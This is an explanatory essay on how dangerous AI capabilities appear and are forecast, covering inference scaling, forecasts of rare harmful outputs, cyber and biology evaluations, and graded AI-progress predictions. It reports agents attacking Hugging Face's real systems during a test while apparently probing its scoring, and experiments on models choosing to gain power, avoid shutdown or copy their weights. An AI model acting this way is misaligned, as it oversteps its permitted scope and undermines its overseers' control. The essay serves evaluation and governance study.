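Since September 2024, developers have trained models to reason step by step without any special prompt. They use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and the training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (Epoch AI, 2025) roughly estimates that these techniques let a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute. Before these techniques, most developers used about a hundred times as much compute on pre-training as on everything after it.

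According to Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), most of the early gain from reinforcement learning came from the longer reasoning it made possible. The first reasoning models cost about 1% more to train than the models they started from, but they could make good use of about 30 times as much reasoning text. On AIME, a mathematics competition, giving a model 100 times as much compute per answer typically raises its score from about 20% to 80%. Ord estimates that a developer would need 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to get the same improvement.

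A model's score on such a test therefore depends heavily on how much the user spends on each answer, and its training compute alone says much less about what it can do. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

By this rule, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference (the computation a model uses to produce answers) performs like one trained with about 10^26.8 FLOP. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold for extra obligations at 10²⁵ FLOP, and a 2023 US executive order used 10²⁶. Both thresholds count only the compute used in training, as *Beyond Training* (2026) points out, so this model would fall below them while performing like a model above them.

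Ord warns against relying too much on the formula. Many ways of spending more inference reach a plateau, and a GPT-4-level model might not benefit from most of a 100,000-fold increase. The gains are largest on tasks with checkable answers, such as maths and programming. An ability that needs a hundred times the usual inference is also expensive, and the developer's chips can run only a hundredth as many copies at once. These limits would slow the spread of a dangerous ability, but they wouldn't stop someone who could pay and needed it only a few times.

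Reinforcement learning may also come to use too much compute to ignore. A chart that xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that its Grok 4 model had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. At that ratio, increasing reinforcement learning compute tenfold would multiply total training compute by 5.5. A threshold on total training compute would cover this increase, but not the compute used for longer reasoning when the model is run.

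### Behaviour that appears once in a million uses

Testers can also miss a behaviour because it is rare, even when they ask the right kind of question. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one in a million requests. A test of 3,000 prompts has a 0.3% chance of showing it, but if a million users ask one question each, there is a 63% chance that at least one sees it. If none of the 3,000 prompts produces a dangerous answer, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as one in a thousand. Developers test on hundreds or thousands of prompts, while leading models receive billions of requests a day.

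Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to estimate these rare failures from a small test. They start from the fact that a prompt which fails to produce a bad answer once might produce it on the thousandth try. Instead of recording whether each prompt worked, they measure its elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows the behaviour. Most of the risk usually comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, so they forecast how high the maximum will go as the number of prompts n increases. Statistical theory about extreme values suggests a formula:

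highest elicitation probability = e^(−c × n^−k)

Here c and k are constants fitted to the ten riskiest prompts in the test. Hu and colleagues used the same formula for pass rates, but with the number of parameters instead of the number of prompts.

Suppose the riskiest prompt in a hundred has a 0.01% probability of producing a bad answer, and the riskiest in a thousand has a 0.1% probability. The negative logarithm of the probability falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it keeps falling by a quarter with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the riskiest prompt in 10,000 will have a probability of 0.6%, in 100,000 about 2%, and in a million about 5%. A developer could foresee the danger before any prompt in the test had produced a bad answer.

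Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. For each, they had a model write 100,000 prompts, fitted the curve to between 100 and 1,000 of them, and forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some missed by far more, which raised the average error to 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold. They were too low, and so falsely reassuring, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from typical prompts.

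To save computing, the forecasts mostly used the probability of one particular dangerous sentence, but a model can give the same information in many other words. A smaller check on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled whole answers, searched them for a telltale keyword, and also gave usable forecasts. No forecast extrapolated by more than a factor of a thousand, and the test prompts came from the same source as the later ones. Real attackers change their prompts when the first ones fail, and ordinary users find new uses for a model, so the riskiest prompts it receives in use may look nothing like those in the test. The tester also has to name the behaviour in advance.

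### Capability and conduct

A capability is something a model can do when someone tries to get it to, while conduct is what it does in a given situation, whether or not anyone wanted it. Step-by-step arithmetic was an unforeseen capability. The chemical experiment by Jones and colleagues was mostly about conduct, because the models already had the information and the question was how often a prompt would get past their training to refuse.

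Testers measure a capability by pushing the model as hard as they can towards the task, and study conduct by putting the model in realistic situations and watching what it does. Jones and colleagues tried forecasting conduct directly. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 different sets of standing instructions, such as to act as a medical or sales assistant, and asked it to choose between two actions, one of which gained it power, kept it running or copied its parameters elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, and by 0.14 where no instructions in the test had led the model to choose the bad option. They caution that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what it does in open-ended work.

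While taking a cybersecurity test in July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked the real systems of the company Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI was testing for hacking skill, so it had foreseen that the agents might have some, and the surprise was mainly where they used it. But the attack also revealed something about the agents' capability, because a test that gives one agent one permitted target can't show what many agents can do against a target nobody assigned.

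### What better elicitation can and cannot fix

Better elicitation narrows the gap between the methods testers tried and the methods people already know. Davidson and colleagues recommend testing with the best enhancements available and treating the result as a lower bound on the model's ability. They also suggest a safety buffer, taking precautions before a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. Anthropic's 2023 policy, for instance, counted a task as passed if the model succeeded one time in ten. Fine-tuning a model on the dangerous task itself, as Snell and colleagues did with harmless tasks, would get closer to the limit of its ability than prompting would.

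Testers cannot use a technique that nobody has invented. They can retest a released model at intervals with newly known techniques, but the people who invent those techniques may use them first. Elicitation also does not help with a skill that nobody has thought to look for, as happened with predicting reoffending.

Searching for the prompt most likely to cause a bad action is a poor guide to a model's conduct. Jones and colleagues note that such a search can find a prompt so odd that no user would ever type it, and can still miss the one that users do type. Developers may learn more about how a model behaves by watching it in use than by running more tests. Davidson and colleagues point out that a company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor what people ask of it and cut off risky uses. The company loses that option if it publishes the model's parameters, because anyone with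 a copy can keep improving the model.

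## How dangerous capabilities have appeared in cyber and biology tests

In 2023 there was no confirmed case of a dangerous AI capability appearing abruptly. People inferred that one could, either because arithmetic skill had appeared that way or because programming skill is also useful to attackers. Since then, testers have measured hacking skill directly in successive generations of models, and researchers have run a large laboratory trial in biology.

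If any failed step ends a network attack, the chance of completing the attack is calculated the same way as the chance of an exact match. If a model completes each of 32 steps with probability p, independently of the other steps, and cannot retry, its chance of completing the whole attack is p^32. The average number of steps it completes before its first failure is p(1 − p^32)/(1 − p).

| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing all 32 | Average steps completed |
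|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 3% | 8.7 |
| 0.95 | 19% | 15.3 |
| 0.98 | 52% | 23.3 |
| 0.99 | 72% | 27.2 |

When the success rate per step rises from 0.90 to 0.98, the average number of steps completed less than triples, but the chance of completing the whole attack rises fifteenfold. This calculation assumes that a model gets one try at each step and that all steps are equally hard. In real attacks, a model can often retry, and some steps are much harder than others.

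### A 32-step simulated attack

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the first complete attack. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

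The formula roughly fits these results. It implies that a model averaging 16 steps has a 95.3% chance of completing each step and a 21% chance of finishing. A model averaging 22 steps has a 97.6% chance per step and a 46% chance of finishing. Halving the failure rate per step, from 4.7% to 2.4%, is therefore enough to take a model from no complete attacks in ten to several. Both models finished less often than the formula implies. This could be chance, since there were so few attempts, but it could also be because the later steps were harder than the earlier ones.

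AISI allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens, and models got further the more tokens they used. Mythos Preview was still improving at the limit. An average of 16 steps therefore partly reflects the token limit AISI chose.

A tester who counted only complete attacks would have recorded zero for every model before Mythos Preview. The step count showed that Opus 4.6 was already getting halfway, and the formula would have put its chance of a complete attack at about one in five. That would have been a useful warning that success was close, but not enough to predict which model would succeed or whether some late step would block every model for another year. On AISI's second simulated network, Cooling Tower, Mythos Preview got stuck in a part unrelated to the industrial equipment the exercise was meant to test, so its failure revealed little about its ability to attack that equipment.

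AISI could count steps on The Last Ones because it had designed the route itself. The network also had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

### A trend that two models broke

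AISI also has a suite of shorter hacking exercises, each with an estimate of how long it would take an expert. AISI uses a model's success rates to calculate its time horizon, the length of task that the model completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends.

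The change of estimate matters a lot for planning, because the horizon grows by a factor of 2.8 in a year if it doubles every 8 months, and by a factor of 5.9 if it doubles every 4.7 months. The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out, so it wasn't the result of a single odd measurement. METR's figures for software tasks gave a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

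Going from 16 minutes to eight hours would take about 4.9 doublings, or 23 months at the faster rate. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. About seven months later, Mythos Preview solved all six of the suite's exercises of eight hours or more on every attempt. The comparison is rough, because Sonnet 4.5 may have been below the trend at the time and six exercises is a small sample. AISI says it is unclear whether the two models were an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one.

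The exercises had also become too easy to measure the models well. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare new models with old ones. Without that limit, the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. A test can't distinguish well between models that pass almost every task or between models that fail almost every task. By May 2026, AISI could tell from the suite that the two models had departed from the old trend, but not by how much.

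In the same month, AISI tested a later saved version, or checkpoint, of Mythos Preview. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. On The Last Ones, a rise from 3 to 6 successes in 10 attempts could easily be chance, so the Cooling Tower result is better evidence of improvement. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI saw this as a sign that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models.

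### Whether Anthropic trained for it

Mythos Preview comes closest yet to the case the 2023 authors had in mind, a general model that turned out to have a dangerous skill its developer hadn't aimed for. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe Anthropic's own tests in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They write that the company did not explicitly train the model to have these skills, which "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy".

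Carlini and colleagues use "emerged" to mean "not trained for", and outsiders can't check whether the model was trained to hack. It is plausible, though, that its hacking skill came from general improvements. Carlini and colleagues say that the same improvements made the model better at both repairing and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's system card for the model also reports "a striking leap in scores" on many benchmarks, as one would expect if the gain in hacking was part of a general one. This supports the view that getting better at programming also makes a model better at hacking.

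The gain was also abrupt, at least from one model to the next. In one experiment, the models had to write working exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) for known Firefox browser flaws that Mozilla has since fixed. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and got part of the way another 29 times.

In a second test, Anthropic ran each model once on roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and rated the worst failure the model could cause on a scale from 1, an ordinary crash, to 5, complete control of the program.

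| Severity of the failure | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Levels 1 and 2 | About 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Level 3 | 1 | A handful at levels 3 and 4 |
| Level 5 | 0 | 10 |

The count slightly more than doubled at the lower levels and rose from zero to ten at level 5, the highest. Giving partial credit makes the change look much less sudden, as Schaeffer and colleagues would have predicted. But it is hard to see how anyone could have worked out the number of level 5 results from Opus 4.6's results at levels 1 and 2, because nobody knew how the levels were related until a model had reached them all.

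In March 2026, Anthropic publicly described Opus 4.6 as "currently far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them". This was true of Opus 4.6, but by the following month it no longer described Anthropic's strongest model. Carlini and colleagues report on about a month of testing the stronger model, so Anthropic may already have had it, or been about to get it, when it published that description. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, later called the difference between the two models a "step-change". They were most concerned that the stronger model could combine separate exploits into a complete attack, which requires many steps to all work.

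### From High to Critical at OpenAI

OpenAI rates its models' hacking skill against thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023. It wrote the thresholds before any model was near them. A model reaches the High threshold if it can develop working exploits for unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions. It reaches Critical if it can develop such exploits for many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

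In *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*, published on 10 December 2025, OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach its High level of cyber capability. It had good reason to, since GPT-5 had scored 27% on a set of hacking exercises in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had scored 76% in November. OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cyber capability in February 2026. This is the best example of foresight in OpenAI's record, but the company hadn't specified a date or score, so the prediction could hardly have failed.

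The step to Critical came with less notice. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, reports that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. It based this conclusion on expert assessments and evaluations from the previous few days. It paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it said it now believed the model met the threshold. *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release two days later, with the most advanced hacking functions limited to a small group of testers.

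The two labels are thresholds, so a model's rating can jump suddenly from High to Critical while its skill improves gradually. OpenAI's evidence has a similar problem to AISI's. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting known flaws, but OpenAI worried that some of the answers had been in Astra's training data, so it built a new version from 20 flaws that researchers had disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on the new version than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far fewer tokens. During the test it also found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported.

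OpenAI learned that Astra might be Critical by testing Astra. Its policy had described what to look for more than two years earlier, which is a form of foresight, and OpenAI found the capability before release. But the posts don't describe any forecast from smaller models that Astra would reach the Critical threshold.

### Zero Energy

After The Last Ones, AISI built harder simulated networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has much stronger security, and AISI deliberately did not plant a route through it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models took over the network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol never took it over.

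This is a rare case of a well-informed body putting its surprise on record. RFJ's *OpenAI pulvérise un test de cybersécurité ultra difficile* (2026) reports that AISI had expected the network to stay difficult for some time. The network had taken five months to design, build and secure, but The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as saying "it was solved the first time we used it". AISI must have begun work on it by the start of July, before OpenAI published its August finding about Astra. AISI did not specify how long "some time" was, so it is unclear how wrong the expectation was.

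Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and cost $168 per run, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. AISI said that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments to test them and built their own tools, a kind of behaviour it hadn't seen on its earlier networks. The range had no planted route, so there was no list of steps to measure against, and nobody had named original security research as something to measure.

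The result has several limits. OpenAI's safeguards were off. The network had automated protection, but no people were watching it, and one standard protection was disabled for technical reasons. A mistake in the network's configuration gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. However, AISI thinks a bigger budget or a human working alongside the model could improve on these results. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises organisations on computer security, published an assessment titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh, a senior NCSC official, as saying that the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He added that the simulated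 network may be more secure than many real ones.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking skill, compared the same two generations on tests with many separate challenges. The largest set, FrontierCyber, uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws. The table shows the scores in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* beside AISI's result.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
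| Zero Energy (AISI) | No run succeeded | Every completed run succeeded |
| FrontierCyber, easy challenges | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

The score roughly doubled on most of Irregular's tests, more than quadrupled on the easy challenges, and didn't change on the hardest ones. Someone who saw only the AISI result would conclude that the skill had appeared suddenly, but on Irregular's tests the earlier model was already succeeding about one time in six.

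I think Irregular's scores better reflect how much the models changed, while AISI's are more useful for judging what the owner of such a network should now expect. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on the easy, medium and hard challenges, which suggests that the difficulty labels don't closely match what is hard for a model. Models did solve the easy challenges first, as a forecaster might have expected, but Sol's scores alone don't show that.

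### Novices in a laboratory

The evidence on biology looks quite different, because researchers there have mostly tested whether a model can help a person, who has to do the physical work. By 2025, leading models had beaten experts on some written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory problem-solving. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether help from such models improved beginners' work in the laboratory.

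In the summer of 2025, researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The tasks simulated the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters off. The staff who judged the results didn't know who was in which group.

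The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. In the group with the models, 4 of 77 participants did (5.2%), as did 5 of 76 in the other group (6.6%). The difference is well within chance. Both groups succeeded much less often than experts had forecast.

Completing all three tasks is another all-or-nothing measure, and finer measures gave somewhat different results. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 stages, and a larger share of the group with the models reached each of 21 stages. On the cell-growing task, 68.8% of that group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and its successful members took about six days less. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that access to the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes a slight hindrance, no effect and more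 than a doubling.

Hong and colleagues decided to do the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing the core tasks. The result therefore doesn't rule out a modest benefit, but it makes a very large one unlikely for these models and users.

Poor elicitation also partly explains the trial's result. Participants with access to the models struggled to get correct answers from them for the most technical task, and 40% never showed them a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. More practiced users might have got more out of the models, although heavier users in the trial did no better at growing cells.

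AISI used a different measure and reached a more worrying conclusion. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus if they had AI models as well as the internet. The finding comes from AISI's first trends report, published after it had studied more than 30 leading systems. Writing a plan is an early step, and Hong and colleagues also found that the models helped people most with getting started. The two results are compatible if models remove the early obstacles but not the later ones, which depend on manual skill.

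In biology, then, high test scores came before a comparable practical effect, which gave early warning of the danger. This is reassuring only about the models of mid-2025. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, half a year after the trial ended, and they caution against treating the result as a worst case. If a beginner has to succeed at several tasks in a row, steady gains on each could steeply increase the number who finish, as they would in the 32-step attack.

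### Who had warning, and how much

Whether these capabilities came as a surprise depends heavily on the observer. The table gives the clearest earlier sign for each cybersecurity case.

| What happened | Earlier sign | Who could see the sign | How long before |
|---|---|---|---|
| First complete 32-step attack, April 2026 | Models began to solve expert-level hacking exercises in April 2025 | AISI | A year |
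| Two models break the trend, April and May 2026 | AISI's estimate of the trend had almost halved in February | AISI, which published it in May | About two months |
| Mythos Preview writes working exploits reliably, April 2026 | Opus 4.6 had managed two | Anthropic | At least a month |
| OpenAI's first model treated as High, February 2026 | OpenAI's post of 10 December | Everyone | About two months |
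| OpenAI releases its first Critical model, 3 September 2026 | OpenAI's post of 7 August | Everyone | 27 days |
| Zero Energy solved, December 2026 | OpenAI's Critical rating of 1 September | Everyone | Three months |

Most of these signs showed that models were improving at hacking, which nobody following the subject doubted. They were much weaker evidence of the timing and size of later advances. The longest period in the table is the year between the first solved expert-level exercise and the first complete attack, but nobody could have predicted that gap from one solved exercise in April 2025. Mythos Preview later solved 73% of the expert-level exercises.

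Developers are the first to learn of a dangerous capability, and they often learn of it quickly. Futurism's *Myth or Legend?*, which draws on reporting by Bloomberg, quotes Anthropic's team of 15 in-house testers on Mythos Preview: "Within hours of getting the model, we knew it was different." Anthropic found the capability through ordinary testing before the public could use the model. Everyone else had to rely on what the company chose to publish. Anthropic first gave access to a limited group of companies and software developers so that they could repair flaws.

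The delay before other developers match a leading model also gives warning to people who run ordinary networks. This matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. In 2025 AISI found that these models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models in hacking skill, and its later tests found a smaller gap. The later tests compared models up to February 2026, and AISI doesn't claim that they predict when open models will repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

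## How forecasts of AI progress have held up

The same capability can surprise some people and arrive when others expected it. Developers know most about their next model but seldom publish forecasts precise enough to be proved wrong. Since 2021, professional forecasters, academic experts and one detailed scenario have given dates and scores for AI progress, and enough of those dates have passed to compare the forecasts with the results. The forecasts have overestimated progress in some cases and underestimated it in others.

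### Maths scores in 2022

In August 2021 Steinhardt's research group launched a contest on Hypermind, a platform for professional forecasters. Contestants predicted the best score that any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June in each of the next four years. They gave probability distributions, so both their best guesses and the ranges they thought 90% likely can be checked against the results. The table gives their forecasts for 2022.

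| Benchmark | Forecast | Result | Inside the 90% range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (hard mathematics problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | No |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in video) | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |
| CIFAR-10 with images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |

The best MATH score in 2021 was 6.9%. The contestants expected 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, so the 2022 result came about three years early. Yet they had expected faster progress than most people in the field. Steinhardt, whose group had built the benchmark, had found the 2025 figure startlingly high. At least one person had told the group that MATH was pointless because it was too far beyond what models could do.

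The contest's prizes were small, at about $80 per participant for each benchmark, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a forecast could be. But Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting team with a good record, around $2,500 to forecast the MATH score for 2026 without that limit. The 50.3% reached in 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of the team's forecast for 2026. Timing also made the error look larger, because the record score appeared on the day the question closed.

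The contestants had hardly any trend to extrapolate, because few people had tried models on MATH and a single low score shows very little about how fast later scores will rise. They gave a narrow range despite this reason to give a wide one. In July 2022 Steinhardt made his own forecasts for June 2023, with another year of data. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, so his median forecast was slightly too high for MATH and slightly too low for MMLU. Two questions are too few to show that forecasting had improved.

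### A skill that nobody had measured

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records predicted when models would gain certain abilities. One question was when a model would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures the ability to troubleshoot laboratory experiments. Most participants expected this to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did it in April 2025, within months of the survey.

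Models had the underlying skill before then. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on test questions in their own specialities, while o3 scored 43.8%. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that helped to create the test, then tried earlier models. It writes in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* that it had not expected to find that models "had already begun to surpass experts a year ago". Matching the best team is harder than beating a typical expert, but the participants expected in the 2030s a development that was already well under way. A scaling law could not have corrected their forecasts, because nobody had yet collected the scores needed to fit one.

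This error mattered by the experts' own estimates. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, but at 1.5% if models matched the top team on the test. Nobody can check either number, but someone who believed both and expected models to reach that result only after 2030 would have planned for a 0.3% risk when their estimate should have been 1.5%.

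Experts made the opposite error on the 2025 laboratory trial with beginners, expecting far more people to finish than did. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) made more accurate predictions than specialists in biosecurity or virology. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028. The specialists seem to have misjudged how much doing laboratory work differs from answering questions about it.

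### Fifteen programming problems

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, industry figures and superforecasters. In late 2025 it asked them to forecast AI scores on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. By the time the institute published these answers, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33%.

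The benchmark's problems change over time, so models may do worse on later sets than GPT-5.2 did on the set from the third quarter of 2025. But the institute's question is about the highest score, so the answer for 2026 can't be lower than 33%, and the median forecast is already too low.

It is less clear how badly the forecast failed. The hard set had only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out in a comment on the institute's post. When the panel answered, the four best models had each solved one, and GPT-5.2 later solved five. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would solve five or more out of 15 about one time in twenty. Since the question is scored on the best of many models, luck could explain part of the gap between forecast and result.

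### The AI 2027 scenario

Some bold predictions have failed too. Elon Musk claimed that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, and *2025 in AI predictions*, which grades public statements, marks this as mostly false. Another person gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and none did. One miss counts against a 60% forecast but doesn't refute it.

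*AI 2027* allows a better test because it makes many numerical predictions. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published this month-by-month account of the near future in April 2025. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the numerical predictions for 2025 with what happened. It gives each one a pace, where 1 means that events moved as fast as the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. The overall pace was about 0.65, so a year of the scenario was taking roughly 18 months.

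That figure averages over categories of prediction. Counting every prediction equally gives 0.75, because 7 of the 15 were about computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, ahead of the $18 billion in the scenario. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose much more slowly than forecast. The best score was 72% when the group predicted 85% by mid-2025, but by then it had risen only to 74.5%, about a fifth of the expected gain.

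Coding ability was progressing at 1.04 times the pace forecast by the central path of the group's 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace forecast by the path on the graph the group had shown readers, which contained an error.

By July 2026 the group had raised its overall estimate to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's pace, and Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its members, was working with 75%. It had also dropped some old predictions from the comparison, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so faster progress doesn't fully explain the rise. During 2025 its members had moved the dates in their other forecasts later, but AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers.

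On one measure, the scenario may even have been slightly too slow. In it, AI made software research at the leading company 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. In November, after weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. The two figures are also not directly comparable, because the scenario's is for the speed of research and METR's is for the rise in scores.

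According to Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team had not foreseen a substantial acceleration, and AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

In recent years, users of Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts, have instead moved to a later median date for "weakly general AI", meaning a single system that passes a fixed list of tests. The earlier date hasn't come, so that forecast hasn't failed, but the users now think it was too early. An older analysis of Metaculus questions about AI found weak and inconclusive evidence that users had expected more progress than occurred.

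### METR's time horizon

Much of the argument about the pace of AI now turns on a single trend, the time horizon that METR's researchers introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They measure it as follows:

1. Pay skilled professionals to do a range of tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and record how long the successful ones take. For some tasks, experts estimate the time instead.
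2. Run the model several times on each task and score the results automatically.
3. Fit a curve for the model's chance of success against the human time, t.
4. Find the human time, h, at which the curve crosses 50%. This is the 50% time horizon.

The curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, a model with a horizon of two hours has an 80% chance on half-hour tasks, 50% on two-hour tasks and 20% on eight-hour tasks. The horizon is a measure of difficulty. It isn't the time for which a model can work unattended, and models usually finish much faster than people on the tasks they get right.

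METR found that the horizon grows exponentially, but the estimated rate depends on where the fit starts. METR (2026) gives three doubling times. The last column of the table extrapolates from Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late November 2025 with a horizon of 320 minutes, to 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

| Data used | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Extrapolated horizon |
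|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 14 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 24 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 49 hours |

In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) reported results from an enlarged set of tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, the steepest trend came closest, and the seven-year trend's forecast was too low by a factor of almost three. The comparison is rough because the tasks had changed and Opus 4.5's true horizon could have been anywhere from 170 to 729 minutes.

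Changing the tasks can alter the trend even when the models stay the same. When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, its time-horizon estimate fell by 57% for an early GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5. The estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131.

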